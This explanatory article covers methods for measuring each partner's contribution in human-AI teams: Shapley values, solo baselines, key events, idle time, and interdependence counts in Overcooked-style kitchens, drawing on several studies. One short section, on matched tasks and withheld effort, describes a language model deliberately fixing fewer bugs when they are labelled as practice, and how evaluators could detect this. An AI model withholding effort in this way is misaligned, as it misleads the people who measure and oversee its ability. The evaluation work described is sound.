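### Why Team B's partners get equal credit

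In Team A, each partner did 18 of the 36 counted steps, so the equal credit matches the work. In Team B, the person did 33 steps and the machine did 3, yet both measures still give the partners equal credit. Every number in Team B's row would be the same if the partners had swapped workloads.

Rearranging the Shapley formula shows where the work drops out:

$$\phi_1 = v(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2)\big]$$

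Each partner gets its solo result plus half of whatever the pair gains or loses by working together. Team B's partners make five soups each alone and six together, four fewer than the sum of their solo results. From the joint round, the formula uses only the total, so it subtracts two soups from each partner's solo result even though the machine's idling caused most of the loss.

When either partner could do the job alone, these measures show what a partner could add to the team, but the evaluator still has to find out what it did. The same is true when the task needs both partners. In Forced Coordination, the two players' Shapley values are equal by definition, even if one is busy for the whole round and the other mostly waits.

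The solo results also give a rough estimate of something the team score couldn't show, which is how much Teams B and C might have achieved if the idle partner had helped. Team A makes as many soups as the sum of its partners' solo scores, while Team B falls four short of its sum and Team C three short. A shortfall is only a warning sign, because two cooks share the same pots and corridors and may not have room to make ten soups.

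A solo baseline also helps identify free-riding, because it shows how much an idle partner could have done. Team B's machine can make five soups alone, which takes 30 counted steps, but it did only 3 steps in the team. The person in Team C did 18 steps alone and 4 with the machine. Social loafing would produce this drop, but so would a fast machine that reaches every onion first.

### Counterfactual credit in teams of language models

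Researchers use difference contributions to train machines as well as to evaluate them. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers each problem without seeing the Thinker's reasoning. The Thinker's credit is the joint result minus this solo result. A correct answer scores one point, so the Thinker earns 1 if its reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

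Removing a partner is informative only if the rest of the team can still produce something. A team without a Solver gives no answer, so this method can't be used to calculate the Solver's credit. Li and colleagues instead give the Solver a reward that combines the team's result with its own solo result.

With one standard training algorithm, counterfactual credit beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 25 to 35 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 57.5 to 45 per cent with Qwen2.5 7B. With a different training algorithm, one model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0 to 84.4. Counterfactual credit also took more computation than the shared reward because it needs the extra solo answers. This is modest evidence that counterfactual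 credit helps, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it works best for every model and dataset.

They describe counterfactual credit as discouraging free-riding, because a redundant Thinker gets no reward when the Solver would have succeeded anyway, but their theorem supports a narrower claim. If the Solver's solo result does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, subtracting it from the shared reward leaves the average training update unchanged. The subtraction can change the noise that the partner's work adds to the shared reward, but it reduces that noise only if the solo result predicts the team's score well enough.

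### A stronger partner and a weaker team

*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) tested whether a team improves when a machine that performs better alone replaces one of its members. The study used a Nintendo game in which teams have one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe. Kogut describes the set-up in *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024). Each participant first played four rounds alone to establish a baseline. Then 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds, with two teams at a time sharing a screen. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI player replaced one member of some teams.

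Playing alone, the machine collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, against 6.4 for the human players, and only 3 per cent of people outperformed it. If solo results added up, replacing a person with the machine would raise a pair's total from 12.8 to 13.9, or about 9 per cent. But in the first round after the change, teams with a machine collected 8 per cent less than teams that kept their original members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and had closed by the last round.

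The human players became less productive and bumped into other players more often, according to Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that automation reduced trust, individual effort and coordination. Lower output alone would not prove that people were trying less, because a player who keeps colliding with a teammate also collects less. In the surveys, 84 per cent preferred human teammates, even though a good team result earned everyone a bonus.

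Part of the loss may have come from changing partners. The comparison teams kept their original members, so the figures do not separate the effect of a machine from the effect of any newcomer. The gap also closed within six rounds, as one would expect if people were getting used to a new teammate. All-human teams sharing a screen with a machine's team also did worse in the first round after the change. They accounted for half of the overall drop, which an evaluator who measured only the machine's team would have missed.

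Low- and medium-skilled teams lost the most, while highly skilled teams collected slightly more ingredients with the machine than before. A machine's difference contribution therefore depends on who it is paired with and when, and it may be negative for one person and positive for another.

### How human-AI teams compare with their better member

In experiments, people usually do better with an AI system than without one, but the pair usually does worse than its better member would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$). In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the teams did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18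 to 0.52).

All but 171 of the 1,955 results, more than nine in ten, came without a solo baseline for the machine, so nobody can work out from them what the person added. Team C would look like a success in such a study, because the person makes three soups alone and six with the machine.

An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern, with a shortfall of 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in this meta-analysis the pair typically did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone, and typically beat both partners when the human was better. People may have overruled a stronger machine too often or accepted its advice in the wrong places, but an average cannot show which.

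The new analysis has some weaknesses. The experiments differ greatly in task, participants and measures. The 171 results come from studies that tested the AI alone, and those studies may be unusual in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples by hand. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. When two partners are about equally good, chance partly decides which one scores higher, and the higher score tends to overstate that partner's ability. This bias probably doesn't explain all of the 0.35 shortfall.

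*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis and found that most omitted features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence that teams did better when participants got this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains over the better partner when people also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. A contribution measured in the first session may therefore be lower than it would be after the same pair had practised, as in the Mario experiment.

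### What a person's solo score predicts

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* that solo skill only partly determines how well people work with AI, so testing people alone cannot replace the team rounds. They analysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants worked alone first and then with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

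Working alone, people answered 55.5 per cent of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised a person's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. Pairs with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they cannot just have been copying its answers. The solo rounds always came first, so practice could have explained the improvement, but a further analysis with a second round of solo work gave much the same result.

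Riedl and Weidmann then estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI. The correlation between the two was 0.64 in the group with the most precise solo scores. Even at the upper end of the correlation's uncertainty range, at least 38 per cent of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to solo ability. The best solo performers were likely to stay near the top when working with AI, but the ranking changed. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew worked with it more effectively but were no better at solving problems alone.

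The pairs in this experiment did better than the meta-analysis suggested they would, perhaps because people could question and correct the AI. In a second dataset, 1,621 people received advice with an explanation but could not reply. These teams did better than people alone where the AI was right, and worse on every question where it was wrong. An average difference contribution can hide this, because the machine looks helpful as long as it is usually right. The same machine with the same partner would look harmful on a harder set of questions.

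### Solo tests as a check on ability

A machine that fails to help may be idle or may simply be unable to do the work. The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark uses solo tests to separate the two. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, built it from 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, including sharing information, handling conflict and taking initiative. Each task has three versions:

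- In the *alone* version, the model works by itself and has all the facts.
- In the *baseline* version, it usually joins a small team in which a scripted teammate behaves well.
- In the *test* version, the scripted teammate creates a problem, for instance by holding back a key fact or by struggling without asking for help.

A model's score counts only the tasks it passed alone. All 19 models passed most of the baseline tasks, but their scores fell in the test version, by between 20.2 points (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) and 46.6 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro). Lack of ability is unlikely to explain these drops, since the models had already solved the tasks alone. The alone version ran only once per task, so some passes may have been lucky, but a model that could not do a task would tend to fail the baseline version too.

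Taking initiative is the aspect closest to free-riding. In these tasks, something needs doing, but it is nobody's job and nobody asks the model to do it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 87 per cent of the tests, Gemini 4 Argon 73 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 54 per cent, while two open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and gpt-oss-120b, passed none. In one task, the model places orders for a university purchasing team and reads that a supplier will raise its prices on Monday. A colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue and placed the order early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders and never opened the queue.

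Most failures of this kind look like oversights. In a closer study of six models, the model never mentioned the need in 88 of 91 failures, and when it noticed a need, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Workload made oversights more common. Three of the stronger models took the initiative in 92 per cent of runs on a quiet day and 72 per cent on a busy one. A model may notice a need without writing it down, so these counts probably understate how often the models saw what was needed. Still, the counts fit a failure to look for work better than a choice to leave known work to others.

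In each task, one teammate follows a script of fixed lines and the others are language models, so none are people. The script gives every model a comparable problem, but a real colleague might complain, do the job without being asked or stop expecting help. The alone version gives the model facts that its teammates would otherwise hold, unlike a solo baseline in Overcooked. It shows that the model can do the task. The benchmark does not run the team without the model, so it does not measure the model's difference contribution.

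### Matched tasks and withheld effort

A solo result measures ability only if the partner tries. An evaluator can check this by giving the partner equally difficult tasks with different descriptions. For example, a language model could be asked to fix two sets of software bugs, one described as practice and the other as work for a customer. If it fixed far fewer bugs in the practice set, a lack of coding skill would be unlikely to explain the gap, and a solo baseline taken only from that set would underestimate the model's ability.

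## Counting who did which part of the work

Besides solo tests of what each partner could do, the evaluator needs a record of what each one did in the joint round. Game software can log every action with its time and the partner who took it. The evaluator then has to decide which actions count and add them up for each partner.

### Key events and the contribution share

A raw count of actions would credit a player who spent the whole round picking up an onion and putting it down again. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by counting only *key events*, the steps that each finished product requires exactly once. In its version of Overcooked, a person and an AI agent make burgers. A beef burger has five key events: cooking the beef, putting it on a plate, adding the bread, fetching the plate and serving. Each event is credited to the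 player who completed it, but only if it went into a correctly delivered burger, so cooking beef that nobody uses earns no credit.

The *contribution share* is one partner's key events divided by everyone's:

$$CR_1 = \frac{KE_1}{KE_1 + KE_2}$$

where $KE_1$ and $KE_2$ are the numbers of key events that the two partners completed. For onion soup, the six counted steps can serve as key events, which gives the human shares already worked out for the three teams: 50 per cent in Team A, 92 per cent in Team B and 11 per cent in Team C. The measure doesn't show whether the partners worked together, since Team A's share would still be 50 per cent if the two cooks had passed ingredients to each other all round.

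Zhang and colleagues used the measure to compare their agent with and without a module for inferring the human's intentions. With the module, the agent's share rose by two percentage points, which is a single key event in a round of ten beef burgers. The team's score did not change significantly, so the score alone would not have shown this small shift.

A follow-up study, *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found larger differences. It compared four designs of language-model agent, using data from 68 university students in two kitchens. In the kitchen based on Asymmetric Advantages, the two designs that did more of the work also had higher-scoring teams. These were both versions of the researchers' own design. They did 62 and 59 per cent of the key events, and their teams averaged 152 and 161 points. The two simpler designs did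 49 and 51 per cent, and their teams averaged 115 and 120.

An agent can also do a high share of the work while its team scores poorly. The same study paired agents with scripted partners that could each do only one job, such as preparing lettuce. With one of the two simpler designs, the model Qwen2.5-72B did 75 per cent of the key events and the team averaged 18 points. With the other, it did 58 per cent and the team averaged 49. Because the share is a ratio, it rises when a partner does less as well as when the agent does more, so evaluators should report the two counts alongside it. If the team delivers nothing, both counts are zero and the share is undefined.

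### Deliveries in the CoGrid experiment

The experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* shows how much depends on which events are counted. The researchers recruited 29 people online to play 20 rounds each with the same trained agent in Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen, and 20 pairs of people to play it with each other. They dropped anyone who was inactive at least 97.5 per cent of the time or was away from the web page for 90 per cent of a round. That left 23 people with AI partners and 18 human pairs.

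The human pairs improved steadily. The human-AI teams showed no significant change over the 20 rounds and delivered far fewer dishes than two copies of the agent working together, which delivered roughly 7.5 per round. The researchers argue that the agent could do most of the task alone, which hid whatever the people were learning. That is plausible, but the gap between the human-AI teams and the pair of agents suggests that the teams could still have improved.

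Over the same rounds, people delivered a growing share of the dishes. According to the researchers, people seemed more inclined to deliver dishes than to put onions in the pot. A three-cent bonus for each dish delivered may have encouraged this, if some participants thought only their own deliveries counted.

The experiment counted only deliveries, and delivery is the last of the nine interactions each soup requires. A person who starts making more deliveries may be doing more of the work, or may have swapped one job for another. Suppose a team makes six soups in an early round and six in a late one. In the early round, the person fills five of the six pots. For two soups, the person also fetches the dish, plates the soup and delivers it. In the late round, the person fills no pots but does the other three jobs for five soups. The machine does the rest of the work in both rounds.

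| What the evaluator counts | Steps per round | Human's share, early | Human's share, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries only | 6 | 33% | 83% |
| Filling the pot, fetching a dish, plating, delivering | 24 | 46% | 63% |
| The same, with each onion placed as its own step | 36 | 58% | 42% |
| All nine interactions | 54 | 67% | 28% |

The person took on more of the work over the rounds according to the first two counts and less according to the last two, although every row describes the same play. The second and third rows cover the same jobs and differ only in whether filling a pot counts as one step or three. Either choice is defensible, so an evaluator should fix the list of events before seeing the results and then check whether the conclusion holds under another reasonable list. The CoGrid researchers' software can save every state and action, which would make a fuller count possible.

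### Idle time and simultaneous activity

Timing the partners removes the need to choose which events to count. Guy Hoffman's work on fluency in human-robot collaboration uses four such measures, each a percentage of the total task time. *Human idle time* and *robot idle time* are the time each partner spends doing nothing. *Concurrent activity* is the time when both are active. *Functional delay* is the total time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next.

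Suppose a round lasts 100 seconds. The person is active for 70 seconds and the machine for 50, including 30 seconds when both are active. Human idle time is 30 per cent, machine idle time is 50 per cent and concurrent activity is 30 per cent. Both are idle for the remaining 10 seconds. If the machine puts an onion on the counter and the person reaches for it four seconds later, those four seconds count as functional delay.

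A player can wait without slacking. A player who has already fetched a dish may have nothing useful to do until the soup is ready, and in Forced Coordination the player with the pot has to wait for onions. In a narrow corridor, standing still may be the most helpful action. CoGrid's action set includes doing nothing, partly so that one agent can wait for another.

A language model may also be idle because it is still computing. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study tested OpenAI's o3-mini alone in a kitchen where each timestep lasted a quarter of a second. The model took about five seconds (20 timesteps) to choose each task, and its cook was active for only 51 per cent of the round. This delay slows the team as much as slacking would, but a faster model or a simpler way of choosing actions would reduce it.

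An evaluator can separate the two kinds of idleness by checking whether the idle partner had a useful step available. If the machine in the 100-second round spent 30 of its 50 idle seconds waiting for soup with everything else ready, only the other 20 count against it. The evaluator must still judge which steps are useful, so measuring time doesn't fully avoid the problem of choosing which events to count.

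A busy partner may also contribute nothing. In the same solo tests, the small model Qwen2.5-3B kept its cook active for 93 per cent of the round and scored −50, because the game deducts points for missed orders. A simple rule-based program was active for 90 per cent and scored 65.

### Steps and interventions on the web

Most work has no recipe that lists the key events. In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) counted every step that either partner took in tasks on websites. CowPilot is a browser extension in which a language model proposes the next action, such as clicking a button, and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. The user can pause the model at any time, take some steps and hand back control. Each pause counts as one intervention, however many steps the user takes.

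Three of the researchers tested the system on 27 tasks, with these averages per task:

| Who did the task | Tasks solved | Machine's steps | Human's steps | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Human alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | – |
| Human with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Human with Llama 8B | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 |

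With GPT-4o, the human took only 15 per cent of the steps but had a much larger difference contribution than the model. Adding the human to GPT-4o raised the success rate by 47 percentage points, while adding GPT-4o to the human raised it by 6. The human's few steps mattered so much because people tended to intervene when the model was stuck or about to do something obviously wrong. The model helped mainly by saving the human almost nine steps per task.

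Llama 8B took 53 per cent of the steps when it worked with a human, but it could solve almost nothing alone, and the pair solved fewer tasks than the human did without it. These results are much stronger evidence that Llama did not contribute half of the success than that it made the results worse. The evidence that it made them worse is weak because the pair solved only about two fewer tasks out of 27, and the three people tested had helped to build the tool.

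Ou and colleagues also recorded how often a task succeeded with the model taking the final step, which happened in 52 per cent of tasks with GPT-4o and 5 per cent with Llama. Like a count of deliveries, this measure gives extra weight to the last step, but it does show whether the model could continue after a correction.

A plain step count can include useless activity as work, because people often intervened only after the model had produced the same invalid action several times, and each repeat is counted. The count also leaves out the human's checking. With GPT-4o, the human has up to five seconds to watch each of the model's six or so steps, or up to about half a minute per task. The log doesn't show whether the person spent that time checking each proposal or not paying attention.

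### Edits, characters and messages

In writing tasks, even the amount of text each partner produced depends on the unit of measurement. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace, where partners could write text, choose or generate images, and chat. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement, so a count of submissions would have credited the human with all of the human-AI teams' output.

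When Ju and Aral measured each partner's share of the characters typed, the AI's share averaged 58 per cent. In human pairs, a partner's share averages 50 per cent by definition, so by this measure the AI wrote only slightly more than a human partner would have. Counting edits alone could suggest that the AI did nearly all the writing, because people with an AI partner made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner.

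The two figures can differ so much because one edit may be a single letter or a whole paragraph. To calculate the character share, the researchers used a rule of thumb that attributed any sudden change of more than ten characters to the AI, since people usually type a little at a time and the AI inserted text in blocks. This rule would credit the AI with a sentence the person pasted in, and the person with a short correction the AI made. The measure also leaves out the images, which were a large part of the task.

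People edited less but sent 56 per cent more messages, and a larger share of those messages concerned the task. Much of their work had moved from writing to giving instructions. Whether they did less work overall depends on how much effort a message takes compared with an edit, which neither count measures.

Some results suggest sensible delegation, and others suggest reduced effort. The AI's share of the text was 6.6 percentage points higher in the minutes around a person's praise for its work, as one would expect if people were handing work to a partner that had proved capable. Teams that left more of the text to the AI also received higher ratings for their text. But people who delegated more submitted fewer advertisements, and Ju and Aral suggest that they may have been less engaged. These are correlations, and nobody in the experiment worked alone, so there is no solo baseline for detecting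 loafing.

### Crediting contributions to the goals

A person who dictates every detail of an essay to a chatbot may type none of the final text. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a system that gives credit for deciding such details. CoTrace breaks a conversation into goals, such as a one-day itinerary for New York, and each goal into requirements that can be checked separately, such as a rest stop after lunch. It then traces each requirement to the remarks that led to it.

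Some of this influence is direct, as when the user asks for a rest stop. Some is indirect. If the chatbot drafts an exhausting afternoon and the user responds by asking for a rest, the chatbot gets some credit for the new requirement. CoTrace also labels each action by its role, mainly *shaping*, which means proposing goals or requirements, and *executing*, which means carrying them out. The contribution of partner $p$ to requirement $r$ in role $\rho$ is

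$$M(p,\rho,r) = \sum_{a} I(a \to r)$$

where the sum covers all of that partner's actions $a$ in that role, and $I(a \to r)$ is the influence of the action on the requirement. A language model identifies the requirements and judges the influence.

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Humans accounted for 75 to 89 per cent of the shaping, depending on the type of task, and the chatbots for 96 to 99 per cent of the execution. The same conversations therefore look human-led or almost entirely machine-made, depending on which role the evaluator counts. The chatbots seldom set the overall goal, but they contributed 33 per cent of the specific requirements in academic writing, 38 per cent in planning and 47 per cent in data analysis.

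The system was more than 90 per cent accurate when the researchers checked samples by hand. Indirect influence is still hard to verify, because nobody can observe whether a draft caused the user's next idea or the user would have had it anyway. The results also depend on how much the partners say. In simulations where language models played both partners, requiring the assistant to send a message before using a tool raised its share of the requirements from 24.5 to 42.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to extra chances to propose plans. Part of it may also come from decisions that the assistant would otherwise have made without announcing them.

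Self-reports are a poor substitute for a log of who did the work. Ten participants planned a trip with a chatbot, rated both partners' contributions, and rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. On a five-point scale, their ratings of their own part in the execution fell by an average of 1.8 points. One participant agreed with the final outputs but realised that "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have adjusted their answers to match the scores on the screen, but nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration.

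Reviewers with better records still disagreed about credit. In a separate test, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review the chatbot logs behind students' assignments. They saw broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student a mark of 0 and the other left the same student's mark at 100.

### Difficult steps, repairs and excluded participants

All of these counts can mislead when steps differ in difficulty. In the burger game, fetching lettuce, putting it on a board and chopping it together count as one key event, the same as picking up a plate. The evaluator can instead weight each step by how long it takes in the solo rounds. If placing an onion takes 5 seconds and each of the other soup steps takes 10, the person's share in the late round of the earlier example rises from 42 per cent of the steps to 56 per cent of the working time. But the weights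 depend on whose solo times the evaluator uses, since a step that is quick for the machine may be slow for the person. Time is also a poor guide to difficulty in work such as programming, where the hardest part may be deciding which line to change.

Repairs can be left out of the count. In the burger game, beef left too long sets the pan on fire, and nobody can cook on it until a player fetches the extinguisher. Zhang and colleagues don't count putting out a fire as a key event, so if a machine keeps burning the beef and a person keeps putting out the fires, the contribution share doesn't change. They did record fires separately, as failures of the team. To measure this shifted work, an evaluator would also have to log who caused each fire and who put it out.

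Researchers may also exclude the least active people before they count anything. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study excluded 12 of its 80 participants, for reasons that included missing data and passive participation. The CoGrid experiment dropped people who were almost completely inactive. This is reasonable when someone has walked away from the computer, but it can also remove the clearest cases of free-riding. Suppose ten people each work with a machine, and eight of them do half of their team's work while two do none. The average human share is 40 per cent with all ten included and 50 per cent without the two inactive people. An evaluator looking for free-riding should report both figures.

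## Checking whether the partners' actions depend on each other

An evaluator can't tell from a contribution share whether two partners worked together or only side by side. To find out, the evaluator has to identify the moments when one partner's action made the other's possible.

Biswas and colleagues developed a way to find these moments in a game log and applied it to human-machine teams playing Overcooked. They released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in March 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Their measure, *constructive interdependence*, counts pairs of actions in which one partner's action makes the other's possible and the object involved ends up in the finished result.

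### Actions as preconditions and effects

The method uses STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971 that describes the world as a list of facts, such as "the onion is on the counter". Each action has three parts:

$$a = \langle pre(a),\ add(a),\ del(a) \rangle$$

The preconditions $pre(a)$ are the facts that must be true before a player can take action $a$. The action makes the facts in $add(a)$ true and the facts in $del(a)$ false. To pick up an onion from the counter, for example, a player needs an onion on the counter and empty hands. Afterwards the player is holding the onion, and it is no longer on the counter.

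Suppose player $j$ acts at time $t_0$ and player $i$ acts $k$ timesteps later. Their actions form an *interdependence* if

$$add(a_j^{t_0}) \subseteq pre(a_i^{t_0+k}), \qquad i \neq j$$

so that what the first action made true is something the second action needed. Player $j$ is the *giver* and player $i$ is the *receiver*. Each interdependence also has an object, such as the onion.

Read literally, the formula is too strict. Putting an onion down also empties the giver's hands, which the receiver doesn't need. The software that Biswas and colleagues describe checks whether any one effect matches any one precondition, which is closer to what they intend.

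Players can pass objects to each other without making progress, so an interdependence counts as constructive only if it meets two conditions. It must be *goal-reaching*, meaning the object ends up in the goal (in Overcooked, a delivered soup). It must also be *non-looping*, meaning the giver does not later get the object back in the same state and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

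### An onion that counts and an onion that does not

Suppose a person and a machine are cooking in Counter Circuit, the loop-shaped kitchen where either could make a soup alone. The person passes an onion to the machine:

| Timestep | Action | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The person takes an onion from the dispenser | The person's hands are empty | The person holds the onion |
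| 14 | The person puts it on the counter | The person holds the onion, and the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter |
| 17 | The machine picks it up | The onion is on the counter, and the machine's hands are empty | The machine holds the onion |
| 21 | The machine puts it in the pot | The machine holds the onion, and the pot has room | The onion is in the pot |

The actions at timesteps 14 and 17 form an interdependence, with the person as giver and the machine as receiver. If the team delivers the soup, it has one constructive interdependence, because the onion reached the goal without going back to the person, and the machine had not held it before.

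Now suppose the machine puts the onion back on the counter at timestep 20, and the person picks it up at 23 and puts it in the pot. The log contains two interdependencies, one in each direction, and the onion still ends up in a soup. But neither interdependency is constructive, because the first ended with the person getting the same raw onion back, and the second gave the person an onion they had already held. The team would have finished sooner if the person had carried the onion straight to the pot.

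Passing an object back and forth is sometimes useful. In a search-and-rescue example from the preprint, a nurse hands over a medical kit to free her hands, then gets it back and uses it to treat a victim. The non-looping test would reject this exchange. Biswas and colleagues suggest adding a label such as "passed temporarily" to the kit's state, so that the kit no longer counts as being in the same state. This works only if the evaluator has decided in advance which exchanges are useful.

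### Finding the pairs in a log

The preprint gives the procedure as an algorithm. In plain terms, the evaluator's software does the following:

1. It translates every timestep into a list of facts, and every action into its preconditions and effects.
2. It goes through the whole round once and lists every object that reached the goal.
3. It goes through the round again, keeping a list for each player of the facts that the player's actions have made true, and removing any that no longer hold.
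4. At each action, it checks whether a precondition matches a fact on the other player's list. If so, it records an interdependence.
5. It checks whether the object reached the goal, whether the giver got it back and whether the receiver had held it before.
6. It counts the interdependence as constructive if it passes every check, and otherwise as non-constructive.

The software also records *trigger actions*, which could make a partner's action possible, such as putting an onion on the counter. It records them whether or not the partner responds. The rejection rate is the share of trigger actions that the partner never acts on.

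As with key events, the result depends on choices the evaluator makes beforehand. If the machine fills the pot and the person plates the soup, the machine's last onion makes the plating possible. This should count under the definition, but the software can detect it only if the list of facts connects the onions in the pot to the finished soup. A person who steps aside to let the machine pass also makes its next move possible, but the count leaves out this kind of help because no object changes hands.

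### The four agents

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents built for *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with a partner they have never met. All four come from training methods published between 2021 and 2023. Each method first creates a varied set of practice partners and then trains the final agent to score well with them. They differ mainly in how they get the variety:

- FCP (Fictitious Co-Play) comes from Strouse and colleagues, who trained 32 agents with copies of themselves. They saved each one at the start, middle and end of training, so the final agent practised with beginners as well as experts.
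- MEP (Maximum Entropy Population-based training) adds a reward for variety when it trains the practice partners.
- HSP (Hidden-utility Self-Play) gives practice partners their own preferences, such as a liking for a particular ingredient.
- COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning) tracks which agents work badly together and uses this to guide further training.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure of FCP that motivated the design of HSP. In a kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup, FCP had learned to make only onion soup. When a person started on tomato soup, FCP added onions to the pot and ruined it. The two players' actions affected each other, but the goal-reaching test would exclude them because the soup was worthless.

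All four methods train the final agent mainly on the team's reward, and their designers relied heavily on reward to judge the results. COLE's designers, for example, measured its performance with expert partners by mean reward. These agents are no longer the newest, but FCP and MEP were still standard baselines in 2026, when *Beyond Partner Diversity* used both.

### A partner that only passes onions

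The first test used a scripted partner in Counter Circuit. The script followed half of a plan that Carroll and colleagues had described, in which one cook puts onions on the counter and the other moves them to the pot, fetches a dish and serves. The agent only had to do the second cook's job. Biswas and colleagues also estimated how many constructive interdependencies there would have been if both cooks had followed the plan. The published table gives these averages over 50 runs:

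| Agent | Reward | Constructive interdependencies | If both had followed the plan | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 0.60 | 4.425 | 89% |
| MEP | 43.33 | 0.83 | 6.59 | 76% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The paper's text gives 1.83 for MEP's constructive interdependencies instead of 0.83. With either figure, MEP and COLE fell far short of the plan. The estimates in the fourth column are hard to interpret because the possible number is zero for HSP and FCP, even though all four agents had the same partner and kitchen. That number may depend on how many soups each team delivered, in which case it isn't a true maximum.

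At the usual 20 points per soup, COLE's 36 points equal 1.8 soups per run, which require between five and six onions. Only 0.60 constructive interdependencies occurred per run, so the partner supplied roughly one in nine of the onions that reached a delivered soup. COLE must have fetched the rest itself, because the scripted cook only put onions on the counter. COLE therefore did nearly all the useful work, even though it worked badly with its partner.

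HSP and FCP delivered nothing, although each could score in the same kitchen with a copy of itself. They may have stood idle, or the scripted cook may have blocked their path or filled the counters. The interdependence count is zero under each of these explanations, so an evaluator would have to look at the agents' movements to tell which is correct.

### Copies and simulated people

The next two tests paired each agent with a copy of itself and with a human proxy. In Counter Circuit, the results were:

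| Agent | Reward with a copy | Constructive interdependencies | Reward with the proxy | Constructive interdependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 100 | 7.52 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 140 | 1.05 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 160 | 4.50 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 100 | 6.02 |

COLE and HSP both scored 120 with copies of themselves, but COLE had more than five times as many constructive interdependencies. An evaluator with only the scores would have judged the two pairs equally cooperative. HSP had the highest reward with the proxy, although the paper's text names MEP. According to the text, non-constructive interdependencies also always outnumbered constructive ones when the agents played with copies in this kitchen. In the table, however, COLE's 6.58 non-constructive interdependencies did not outnumber its constructive ones, and FCP had none of either kind.

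In Forced Coordination, where a barrier makes both partners necessary, constructive interdependencies were much more common, ranging from 16 to 30 with copies and from 24 to 35 with the proxy.

These numbers are useful for broad comparisons but not for judging small differences. The published paper calls them averages, while the preprint says they describe the best team for each agent. Neither description fits well, because averages would seldom all be exact multiples of 20, as these rewards are, and a single run can't contain 10.23 interdependencies. In each kitchen, MEP also has the same count of constructive interdependencies with both partners (1.05 in one kitchen and 29.5 in the other), even though its rewards differ. This looks like a copying error.

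"Human proxy" also means something different in this study. Carroll and colleagues' original proxies imitated recorded human play, and they played worst in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens used here. Biswas and colleagues instead took simulated partners from a testing toolkit by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*. Those partners never learned from human play. Each learned from a reward of the form

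$$r_w = r + \phi \cdot w$$

where $r$ is the ordinary game reward, $\phi$ records which events have just happened and the weights $w$ make the partner like some events and dislike others. One partner might get extra reward for handling dishes, for instance. The toolkit then selects partners that call for different responses.

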